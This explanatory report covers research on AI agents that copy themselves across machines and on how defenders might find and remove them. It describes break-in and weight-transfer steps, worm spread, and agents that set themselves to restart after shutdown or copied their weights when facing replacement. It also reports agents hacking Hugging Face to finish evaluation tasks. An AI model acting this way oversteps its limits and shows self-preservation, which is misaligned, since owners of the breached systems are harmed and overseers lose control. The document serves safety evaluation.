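# Testing self-replicating AI agents against active defenders

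## Replicating agents, their tests and their opponents

In autonomous replication, an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR have each named it as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. The worry is that anyone with access can switch off a program on a single machine, but to stop a program that has spread, someone has to find and disable every copy. Researchers can now produce the whole process in the laboratory, but almost none of their tests include a human or automated opponent that tries to stop the agent.

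### The agent and its parts

An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps by itself. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever has them can run the model. Its harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory.

An agent's weights take up far more storage than its harness. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download, fill about 119 gigabytes, and researchers ran the model on two expensive graphics processors (GPUs). A harness is ordinary software, often free, and the difference between two agents on the same harness can be a few pages of text.

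In a hypothetical case, an agent does clerical work for a small firm and holds the login to the firm's cloud account. One night the agent rents a second server, copies itself there and starts the copy. Forty minutes later an alert fires, and an analyst revokes the credentials that the agent used, but this may not stop the copy.

### From one machine to the next

The firm's agent had to reach another computer, gain access to it, copy its files over, start the copy and keep it running. Renting a computer made the first two steps easy because the agent needed only a login and someone else's money, but an agent without an account has to break into one.

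Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave their agents the address of a web application with one security hole and told them to exploit it. In a typical successful run, the agent examines the site, identifies the type of hole and uses it to get a username and password. It then logs in to the machine and takes full control. After checking for a GPU and enough disk space, it transfers the weights, installs the software that serves the model's answers, starts it and sends a test question. If the copy answers, it counts as a replica and the run counts as a success. In these experiments, the replicas included both the weights and the harness.

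That score doesn't depend on how long the copy keeps running, so a replica that an analyst deletes a minute after its first answer counts as much as one that lasts a year. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does test persistence in RepliBench, its collection of replication tasks. Its other tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks. But these tasks are simplified, and AISI points out that a real attempt would require an agent to take several such actions in sequence without being detected.

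Researchers also define "self-replication" differently, which makes their figures easy to miscompare. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only a complete replica, with weights, application code and the software environment to run them. AISI reserves the term for models that copy themselves without being explicitly prompted to, whereas Air and colleagues did prompt models to copy themselves. The broad sense is the useful one for defenders, who have to remove a working copy from the server whether or not it is complete or the model was told to make it.

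### Copying the model, or only its instructions

An agent can copy itself without copying its model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, uses the example of OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular early that year. The text files that give an OpenClaw agent its character and aims total about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of the Qwen weights. To copy itself, such an agent rents a server with its owner's login, downloads OpenClaw from the public repository, adds its own text files and starts the program. The copy then sends its requests to a model hosted elsewhere, usually by a company that sells access to it.

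If the firm's agent is of this sort, the analyst can disable it in several ways. Revoking the key to the model service leaves the copy on the rented server with no model to call. Revoking the cloud login prevents the agent from renting more servers, though the one it has already rented may keep running until somebody shuts it down. The essay also mentions cutting off the agent's money and exploiting security flaws in the harness. A model company is in an especially strong position because it could in principle disable many copies at once. It has less power if the agent can switch to a competitor's model or to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. At the time of the essay, only the most capable models could sustain an agent over long tasks, but the essay predicts that this will change.

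A copy that has its own weights does not need the model service's key. Once the transfer is complete, as Air and colleagues note, the replica needs nothing from outside, so the analyst has to get access to the machine. But such a copy is large, and a transfer of a hundred gigabytes is visible on a network, as is a GPU that suddenly becomes busy. Renting the two GPUs for the larger Qwen model costs $5 to $8 an hour, while smaller Qwen models run on one GPU for $1 to $2 an hour.

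These signals are less reliable than they sound, because companies that work with AI move large models around every day. In some runs, instead of copying the weights from the old machine to the new one, the agent downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models. A defender who watched only for traffic between the two machines would have missed that.

Some of the published figures come from runs in which the agent installed a different model from its own. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are commercial models with no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen's instead, which left a working agent running Qwen on the target. These runs are good evidence that the agent can break in and install a model, but not that Claude or GPT could get its own weights out of its developer's data centre.

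### Ability, inclination and who started it

A replication test can measure an agent's capability, which is whether it can replicate if it tries, or its propensity to try. The success rate can therefore depend on whether refusals are counted. The larger Qwen model produced a replica in 9 of the 47 first-stage runs in which it accepted the task, or 19%, but it refused the task in another 77 runs, and including those lowers the rate to 7%. The higher figure is the better estimate of what the model can do once it has been persuaded to accept. Air and colleagues found that they could often persuade it by presenting the job as a hacking contest or a safety test.

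Most evidence on models' propensity to self-replicate comes from situations that researchers set up to test it. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. They also report that, as of December 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the agents that AI companies use internally, separates means, motive and opportunity. Means and motive correspond roughly to capability and propensity. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards around it, including any active defender.

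Either a person or the agent itself can start the replication. A person could release an AI agent as a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. That person can pick an open-weight model, use some extra training to remove its tendency to refuse, and pay for the first server. Starting is harder for an agent acting on its own initiative. If it runs on a leading company's model, it must first copy out the model's weights, which may need specialised hardware to run, or use a different model.

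The analyst in the invented case sees much the same evidence, an unfamiliar server and a login at an odd hour, whether the firm's agent acted alone or a person released a worm. Eviction means removing a running copy and the access that would let it return. The analyst gains more from it if the agent acted alone, using the firm's money, because eviction may well end the incident. A person who released a worm can open a new account the next morning and try again, having learned what set off the alert.

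### Three levels of opposition

Air and colleagues ran undefended tests, in which nobody detects, removes or responds to the agent. Each target was a web application with one fairly easy security hole and login credentials stored where real applications rarely keep them. The targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. In the firm's case, the equivalent would be a cloud account with no spending limit, no alerts and nobody on duty.

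Passive defence is protection fixed in advance, such as patches, firewalls and rate limits. The firm might, for example, have required a second person's approval for any new server. AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is a demanding example. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The runs did not test replication. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

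The absence of a security team matters because an agent can keep probing a fixed barrier without consequence. After an earlier test, which used the model Claude Mythos Preview, AISI noted that its simulated networks imposed no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. An agent in such a test has no reason to avoid detection, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do if it had to.

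An active defender is a person or program that looks for the agent during the test, removes it and changes tactics in response to it. The firm's alert alone would not qualify, because it doesn't remove the agent. An analyst who acts on the alert does qualify, provided that the analyst keeps looking and adapts if the copy comes back. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests with a defender from conventional simulations by who can change the network. In a conventional simulation, the network changes only in response to what the attacker does. A defender can also change it, so a password that worked ten minutes ago may stop working.

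A real incident in July 2026 looks like a larger version of the firm's. Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and staff then removed the attacker's foothold, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. They also changed their alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed their response.

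Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were, but they turned out to be OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve evaluation tasks, as a way to complete them. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had published its account. The incident involved hacking and defence, not replication. It fits neither description of who starts such incidents very well, because people had set the agents to work but the agents came up with the attack themselves.

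### Putting an opponent into a test

Researchers have several ways to stage the kind of defence that Hugging Face's staff had to mount in a real incident. A cyber range is a closed network of simulated machines built for attack and defence tests. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards institute NIST, recommends them as a safe and legal place to practise. A blue team is the group that defends the network in an exercise, typically over a significant period by NIST's definition. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use. It looks like a worthwhile target so that its owners can observe whoever interacts with it, as TechTarget's *What is a honeypot?* explains. In a live-internet trial, the agent can reach real systems outside the test environment and the people who look after them.

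According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent that treats every machine as disposable can persist if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. The reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy makes before its removal, expresses the same comparison. In a test without an opponent, nobody removes copies, so any agent that can copy itself at all will meet the condition.

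Informed people differ on how well replicating agents would fare against defenders trying to remove them. Air and colleagues compared the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication took with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. On those numbers, defenders would respond far too late. METR was more confident in defenders, at least when they are trying hard. In its *June 2026 progress report*, it judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, in February and March 2026, but could not have made it robust to a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months, and models have since become much better at breaking into networks.

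Neither estimate comes from observing replicas and defenders compete for the same machines, so it is unclear whether success in a laboratory without defenders predicts survival against them.

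## What tests without defenders have shown

Between March 2025 and June 2026, laboratory agents went from copying themselves onto a computer researchers gave them to breaking into one machine after another and leaving a working copy on each. None of these tests included active defenders. Each test also left out different parts of the problem, so differences in success rates between tests may reflect the set-up more than the model.

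### Early tests

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on another machine, giving each ten trials. To succeed, an agent had to copy both its weights and its harness, and the copy had to answer a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best two, one from the French company Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, each succeeded seven times.

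The agents' instructions included the login for a service that provided a fresh container with its own GPU, so they didn't have to break in anywhere. A container is a sealed-off compartment that behaves like a separate computer. The new one was on the same physical server as the original, and the agent's files included scripts for starting the model. The researchers added some obstacles, such as leaving necessary software off the installation list. Even so, the task was much easier than later ones, which helps explain why a Qwen model from 2024 reached 70% when GPT-5, a far stronger model, scored zero in a later study.

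In the main trials, the only pressure on the agents was a time limit of two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones. Pan and colleagues compare this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that the AI is escaping, but they based it mainly on how long the files took to transfer. The limit also didn't depend on how noticeable an agent's actions were.

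RepliBench, which came out a month later, tests the steps of self-replication separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, but by a lenient measure that counts a single success in ten attempts as a pass. Repeated attempts would be riskier on a defended network, since each failure gives somebody another chance to notice the agent.

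The best-known trend in this field comes from these tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The 60% figure is an average over separate, simplified tasks, so it doesn't mean that a model replicated itself in 60% of attempts. If a complete attempt needed four such steps and each independently worked 60% of the time, the whole attempt would work about 13% of the time.

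The average also combines uneven results across steps. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. That judgement is now a year old, and the next study showed that models were quickly improving at one of the weak steps.

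### Breaking in and copying in one attempt

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, combined hacking and copying in a single task and ran different versions of it more than 1,000 times in total. Four of the eight milestones they tracked cover the break-in, ending with full control of the machine. The other four cover the copying: finding the model's files, moving the weights across, starting the model and getting an answer from it.

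The table gives the share of runs that reached four of these milestones on the first target, counting only runs in which the model accepted the task.

| Model | Runs accepted | Full control | Weights moved | Model started | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
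| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 85 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% within the Claude family, which got most of the attention, came almost entirely from getting better at moving a very large model to a new machine and making it work. It can't reflect better hacking, because Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in every run. Opus 4 moved the weights in only 8 of its 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and usually started the model, but few of the models it started ever answered. Opus 4.6 moved the weights and got the model working most of the time. GPT-5 never started a model, even in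 the 20 runs in which it moved the weights.

This is roughly the weakness AISI saw in 2025, when models struggled to install copies of themselves. Anthropic's Claude models largely overcame it on easy targets within nine months. The test couldn't show whether their hacking ability had also improved, because every Claude model broke in nearly every time.

The larger Qwen model lost the most runs at a different step, the handoff to a second agent. It gained full control 30 times, but a second agent started work on the copying in only 15 of those runs. Air and colleagues had split the job between two agents because a single Qwen session tended to run out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Claude and GPT did the whole job in one session with a different harness, so differences between the model families may partly reflect the harnesses. Once the larger Qwen's second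 agent had moved the weights, the copy answered every time.

Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to sessions that ran out of context and transfers that timed out, rather than to limits in the models' abilities. A better harness would probably fix many of these failures. But moving a hundred gigabytes and starting a model on a GPU are also slow and conspicuous, so the agents were weakest at the stage where a defender would have the most to notice, and in an undefended test they can spend as long as they need on it.

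### Counting refusals, and counting Claude's copies

The published success rates exclude runs that the model refused. Opus 4.6 refused only 4 of 40 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its rate from 81% to 72%. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82, so its rate falls from 33% to 15%. Qwen3.6-27B's rate falls only from 33% to 27%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B therefore have equal rates only on the runs they accepted. Even that result is uncertain, because GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 accepted runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%.

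Small details of wording could change how often a model refused. The larger Qwen model refused in none of its 114 runs against the second target but in 327 of 421 against the third. Air and colleagues suspected that the third target's name, which appeared in the prompt, was causing the refusals, so they built an alternative target with a different name.

The Claude and GPT figures need another qualification, because those agents installed Qwen's weights instead of their own. In some versions they also copied their harness and adjusted it to use Qwen on the new machine, but the new agent still had a weaker model than the original. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy 81% of the time. That copy would have Qwen's abilities when it attacked the next machine, so multiplying 81% by itself is not a valid way to estimate how far such an agent would spread.

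### From one copy to the next

Air and colleagues tested in two ways whether a copy could make further copies. In the first, they saved the state of a machine on which the larger Qwen model had installed itself, then started many new runs from that state against a second target. They repeated this step for a third target. The model produced a working copy in 9% of accepted runs at the second target and 6% at the third, compared with 19% at the first. It gained full control in more than 90% of runs at both later targets, so most failures again occurred during copying.

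Each of these rates applies only if the previous step worked. With only one try at each machine, a chain would get through all three about once in 1,000 attempts. Retrying greatly improves those odds, and an agent on an unwatched network can retry without limit.

The second test used rented machines instead of containers. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, with one prompt, on a server in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, copied its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Each target had a different kind of security hole. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers then stopped it while the last copy was still working.

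This chain shows that a freely available model can spread over ordinary internet connections between unrelated hosting companies, without the researchers resetting anything between steps. A single successful chain doesn't show how often that would work. If every step were as hard as Qwen3.6-27B's first target in the laboratory, three first-try successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. The agent also didn't have to find its targets, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the name "target-1" led to the next one.

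All the models in this study date from before the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have since beaten much better protected networks. Success rates on these targets would very likely be higher today.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

An ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of security holes, so defenders can stop it by patching them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that examines each machine and works out an attack to suit it. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, with no extra training.

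The researchers released it on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices such as cameras and sensors. They did 15 runs, each of which began with one agent on one machine and lasted seven days. Here the agents had to find out for themselves which machines were on the network and what weaknesses those machines had.

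The agents correctly identified a machine's security hole in 82% of attempts and gained administrator access in 44%. They started a copy on 88% of the machines they had taken over. In an average run, they took over 23 machines and put copies on 20, or 62% of the network. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers inspected every machine directly instead of relying only on the worm's logs.

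The agents could take over most of the network despite a 44% success rate because they kept trying. When one copy failed to break into a difficult machine, another would attack it later, perhaps with a different approach. About two-thirds of the failed break-ins came from faulty attack code, where the agent had the right idea but made a mistake in carrying it out. On a monitored network, many of these mistakes would leave traces, and a lockout after several failures might have ended some of the attempts. The runs don't show how successful the worm would be against these defenses.

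Three of the machines had security holes that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agents could look up the published descriptions, and they gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore exploit a new hole while many companies are still installing the patch. This is a particular problem for passive defence, which depends on up-to-date software.

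### What the worm copied

The 88% copying rate isn't comparable with the rates in the Palisade study, because Guan and colleagues gave their small model purpose-built tools that packaged the worm, installed what it needed and launched it. They did this because the model had made frequent errors when it tried to install itself. With the tools in place, the model stepped in mainly when they failed. Palisade's agents had to work most of this out for themselves.

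In the 15 main runs, the copies also contained only the harness. The researchers had 30 GPUs in total for all the runs, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the imitation network, and every copy sent its requests there. They tested full copying separately on the five machines meant to have GPUs, and gave the agent the administrator's login. The agent got both the weights and the harness running in 69% of 32 attempts. Copies that used a model running elsewhere worked in 94% of attempts.

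Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies are designed to switch to another machine with a GPU if they lose the one they were using. The main runs didn't test this, one of the study's larger claims. In those runs, each copy passed its requests back through its parent, and its parent's parent, until they reached the machine where the run began. Anyone who had found that machine and switched it off would probably have left every other copy without a model, but nobody was looking for it.

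### What the tests left out

The three studies of complete replication differ in what they omitted.

| | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | None | None | Ordinary logging, but no detection software on the machines |
| Rate limits | None described | None | None described |
| Responders | None, only a time limit | None | None |
| Search for targets | Not needed, since a service supplied the machine | Not needed, since the prompt gave the address | Agents searched, but every machine had a security hole |
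| Scarce GPU machines | No, the new machine came with a GPU | No, every target had enough GPU memory | Partly: five machines were meant to have GPUs, but copies used a shared pool |

RepliBench is not in the table because it doesn't combine its tasks into a single replication attempt that a responder could interrupt.

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, described the Palisade test environments as "like soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that copying a full language model is not like copying a small worm. Both objections are reasonable, but they are predictions that none of these teams tested.

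Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that an agent can reach, break into and use to run a model. Only a small share of servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. Guan and colleagues stress how common the hardware has become, and estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years. These claims are compatible because most of those GPUs presumably can't be reached through a web page with an obvious vulnerability. The worm's design also eases the shortage by letting machines without a GPU use the GPUs of other machines. This makes more machines useful to the worm, but it also lets defenders focus on the smaller number that have GPUs.

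Some of the omissions put the agent at a disadvantage. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. It didn't cover its tracks or disguise its traffic, and it reused the same stolen passwords from machine to machine in a pattern that monitoring software could be trained to detect. A criminal would want a worm that was harder to notice. The published rates were measured without stealth or monitoring, so it isn't obvious how a stealthy agent would do on a monitored network.

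### Do copies outrun responders?

Air and colleagues argue that copies would appear faster than people could find and remove them. They base this on 30 to 60 minutes per copy and a median detection time of ten days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a longer median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

The first half of the comparison is too fast because it covers only successful attempts on targets already chosen. If one attempt in three succeeds and failures take as long as successes, a new copy would take an hour and a half to three hours, plus the time needed to find a suitable machine. The pace also can't hold for long, because a population that doubled every hour would pass 16 million after one day, which is about the total number of data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate were shipped in four years.

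Agents spread much more slowly when they had to study each machine for themselves. Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, and its numbers grew steadily before levelling off, instead of doubling repeatedly. It would still have taken over most of the network within a week, well before the median company notices an intruder, which takes 14 days.

The median is weak support for that conclusion because it comes from intruders who mostly try not to be seen. Espionage groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall figure largely to intruders who hide for long periods in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers, where the usual monitoring doesn't reach. A copy that moves a hundred gigabytes and then keeps a GPU busy is much less stealthy. The median probably also underrepresents attacks that were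 stopped quickly, because a company that stops an attack in its first hour has little reason to call in Mandiant.

An agent that makes more copies of itself is also more likely to be noticed. If each copy alone would go unnoticed for a median of 14 days, with the same chance of discovery every day, the median time until somebody notices at least one of 20 copies is about 17 hours. This assumes that the copies are discovered independently, which overstates the defender's chances, because monitoring that misses one copy may well miss them all for the same reason. Still, a comparison that uses the detection time for one quiet intruder ignores the effect of having many copies.

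However, defenders still have to remove a copy after detecting it, and the detection figure doesn't measure that work. Palisade's public simulator of how such agents might spread also leaves out removal. According to the paper, users can set the number of targets, the network speed, the time period and the success rate. Without a setting for removal, the simulator can show how fast copies might appear but not whether they would last.

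The evidence supports a narrower claim than Air and colleagues make. An agent that finds a vulnerable machine can copy itself before most human teams would react to that break-in. Whether the copies as a group survive the response depends on how quickly defenders who have found one copy can find the rest.

The closest any of these studies came to testing agents against a defender was by accident. In one run, Guan and colleagues unintentionally packed a file of administrator passwords in with the worm's code. The agents found and shared the passwords and spread very rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and filled much of the network again. In two other runs, without being asked, an agent had set its machine to restart the agent automatically if anyone shut it down.

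The researchers left the password run out of their main results. It was hardly a fair test of the worm against a defender, since they weren't trying to defend the network. They had stopped nearly all the copies, but the passwords still worked. An analyst trying to remove the worm would have changed the passwords too.

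## What a test with defenders could establish

New passwords would have slowed the worm in that accidental run. Whether they would have stopped it depends on how fast the copies multiplied and how fast an analyst could find and remove them. The tests without defenders measured only how fast the copies multiplied. A test with defenders could measure both speeds, if the researchers first define survival for an agent.

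### What counts as surviving

In the weak sense, an agent survives if a spare copy takes over when somebody deletes the running one. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes a test of this kind. The researchers added code that caught the shutdown signal and gave the model a new task, to replicate before it was killed. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* has a harder version, in which an agent balances the load on a service while an automated process periodically scales services down to free up resources. That process removes copies, but it isn't an active defender, because it doesn't look for the agent or respond to what the agent does.

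Weak survival takes little skill. Ordinary cloud software restarts crashed programs automatically, but that doesn't make a web server hard to shut down. Strong survival requires copies to persist while a defender who knows something is wrong searches for them, removes them and blocks their return. An agent could pass every test of weak survival and still be eliminated within an hour of the first serious search.

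A claim that an agent survives well means little without a description of the defenders it faced. One analyst on a night shift is a different opponent from a team of ten with monitoring software on every machine. The result also depends on what the defenders have the power to do. Some teams can only clean their own machines, while others can get a cloud provider to close an account or a model company to revoke an API key.

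The defenders' knowledge matters about as much. They may know nothing, they may know there is an intruder, or they may know the intruder is an AI agent and have a sample of its files. With a sample, they can search every machine for the same files. The length of the test has to fit what they know. If companies take a median of 14 days to notice an intruder, a one-day test with unsuspecting defenders mostly measures whether anyone happened to look.

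The researchers also need a rule for counting copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a system as a member of the population only if it is active and can help add further members. Copied weights on a disk don't count, and neither does a restarted program that can do nothing more. This is stricter than the rule in most replication tests, where a copy counts once it gives a single answer.

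A workable definition is that an agent survives for T hours if, T hours after the defenders start work, at least one copy is still running on a machine the researchers didn't give it, and that copy can still make more. Along with T, the researchers have to report how many defenders there were, what they knew and what they had the power to do. They should also keep monitoring the network after the defenders declare it clean, because an agent with no running copies can still come back through a scheduled task or a stolen password.

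### Copying against removal

In a simple model, each copy makes b new copies per hour and defenders remove each copy at a rate of d per hour, with both rates constant and the same for all copies. On average, a copy then lasts 1/d hours and makes b/d new copies in that time, so the reproduction number is R = b/d.

If R is at most 1, the population is certain to die out eventually. If R is above 1, it can still die out, because the first few copies may be unlucky. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to that copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the birth of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two lines of descent, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So:

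q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b, and the second applies when R is above 1. A population that starts with n copies dies out only if all n lines fail, which has probability (1/R)^n. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (Sagitov and Shaimerdenova, 2012) gives this standard result, along with versions for limited time and limited room.

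The numbers in the table are illustrative, not a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that an attempt takes 45 minutes, the middle of the range that Air and colleagues reported, and that each copy starts a new attempt as soon as the last one ends. Air and colleagues measured the 33% and 81% rates on undefended laboratory targets.

| Success per attempt | New copies per hour (b) | Defenders win if a copy lasts less than | R if a copy lasts a day |
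|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.08 | 56 minutes | 26 |
| 33% | 0.44 | 2.3 hours | 11 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 7.5 hours | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 75 hours | 0.3 |

At a 33% success rate, defenders have to remove copies within about 2.3 hours on average. At 1%, they have 75 hours, which a team that works only on weekdays might manage. Real networks are harder to break into than the laboratory targets, so the rows with lower success rates are probably more realistic. The 81% row is the least realistic, because Claude's copies ran on Qwen.

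Defenders gain far more by removing copies early than by removing them late. If copies last 4.5 hours in the 33% case, R is 2. A population that starts from one copy then dies out half the time, but one that starts from five dies out only 3% of the time.

The model also shows how a short test can mislead. Suppose that R is 0.9, so the population will eventually die out, and that the test begins with 20 copies at the 33% rate. After 24 hours there is still a 58% chance that at least one copy is running, so a test that ended then would often record a survival. After a week the chance is below 0.1%. *EVOMAL* (2026) had a similar problem when it studied the spread of infected "skills" that coding agents write and store for later use. It estimated a reproduction number for them, but its five rounds were too few to show whether the infection would die out or fill the library.

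### When the rates change

Neither rate would stay constant in practice. The birth rate falls as the agent runs out of machines to take over. If defenders clean machines but leave the security holes open, the copies tend to settle on a fraction 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines, or half of them when R is 2. If defenders also patch the machines they clean, the number of targets keeps shrinking until the copies have no machines left to spread to.

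Chance also matters more when room is limited. Sagitov and Shaimerdenova show that a population with a size limit always dies out eventually, but that the time this takes grows roughly exponentially with the limit. With R at 2 and the 33% rate, a population with room for about ten copies lasts around eight days on average, and one with room for 20 lasts more than three months. An agent could therefore die out by chance on a small cyber range even if it would have persisted on a large company's network.

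Failed attempts can raise the removal rate. Suppose defenders notice copies only when an attempt fails, and some share of failures leads them to remove the copy responsible. At a 33% success rate, R falls to 1 when about half of failures lead to removal. At a 1% success rate, R falls to 1 when only about one failure in a hundred does. An agent that succeeds more than half the time keeps R above 1 even if every failure gets a copy removed, though in reality its successes would attract attention too. The agent can respond by working more slowly and quietly, which lowers both its replication rate and its removal rate. Tests without defenders can't show whether this would raise R.

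Removal also tends to start late and then speed up, because defenders who have found one copy know what to look for. If nobody notices for 12 hours at the 33% rate, and targets are plentiful, one copy becomes about 200. If the defenders then cut the average life of a copy to two hours, they take nearly three days on average to remove the last one, by Sagitov and Shaimerdenova's formula. If they cut it to one hour, they take about ten hours. In this example, a team that is slow to notice can still do fairly well if it cleans up quickly. The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't change its methods during the clean-up, which a capable agent might do.

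The defenders' capacity is also limited. A team that can remove at most four copies an hour keeps up with nine copies at the 33% rate but falls behind with ten. Matta, Di Mauro and colleagues simulated a defender who divides a fixed capacity among three parts of a network in *Multiple Cyber-Threats Containment via Kendall's Birth-Death-Immigration Model*. Infections grew exponentially when capacity was 80% of the combined infection rate and remained under control when it was 110%.

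Their model also allows for new infections from outside, which matters if a person is behind the agent. Suppose R is 0.9 at the 33% rate and somebody releases a new copy about once a day. At a random moment there is about an 80% chance that no copy is running, but the population never dies out for good because new releases keep restarting it. The people who run a test therefore have to say whether anybody may restart the agent after an eviction.

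### Removing every copy at once

So far, the model includes only removals of one copy at a time. In common-cause removal, a single action removes many or all of them. For example, a model company might block the account that every copy uses, or a defender might switch off the one machine that runs the AI model for all the others. If there is a 10% chance each day of an event that removes every copy, the chance of lasting 30 days is at most 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, however large R is.

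*Markov branching processes with disasters* (Hermann and Pfaffelhuber, 2018) covers the case where a share p of the copies survives each event. The population has a chance of lasting only if b − d is greater than the rate of events multiplied by ln(1/p). In the 33% case, if events happen once a day on average and miss 1% of the copies, copies have to last about four hours between events, instead of 2.3, for the population to have a chance. That is harder but not impossible. An event that missed no copies would make extinction certain, but an agent that copies this fast could recover from one that missed 1%.

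The copies that survive an event probably have something in common, such as using a different cloud provider or running their own model, so the same action would miss them again the next day. The formula instead assumes that copies survive at random. Copies of only the harness are the most exposed, but even copies with their own weights may share a password, a security hole or a recognisable set of files.

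Common-cause removal also makes averages misleading. In the example with one event a day, the average number of copies across runs rises without limit once b − d exceeds about 0.04 per hour, but every run ends in extinction unless b − d exceeds 0.19 per hour. Between those values, a few runs go a long time without an event and reach enormous numbers, which raises the average even after most runs have died out. Researchers should therefore report how many runs had survivors, and for how long, alongside the average number of copies.

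### Groups that do better than their members

Crawley and Tanaka drop a different assumption, that copies work separately. In their model, agents that share discoveries succeed more often as the group grows, so a population can have a threshold size below which it shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists see the same pattern in animals that depend on cooperation.

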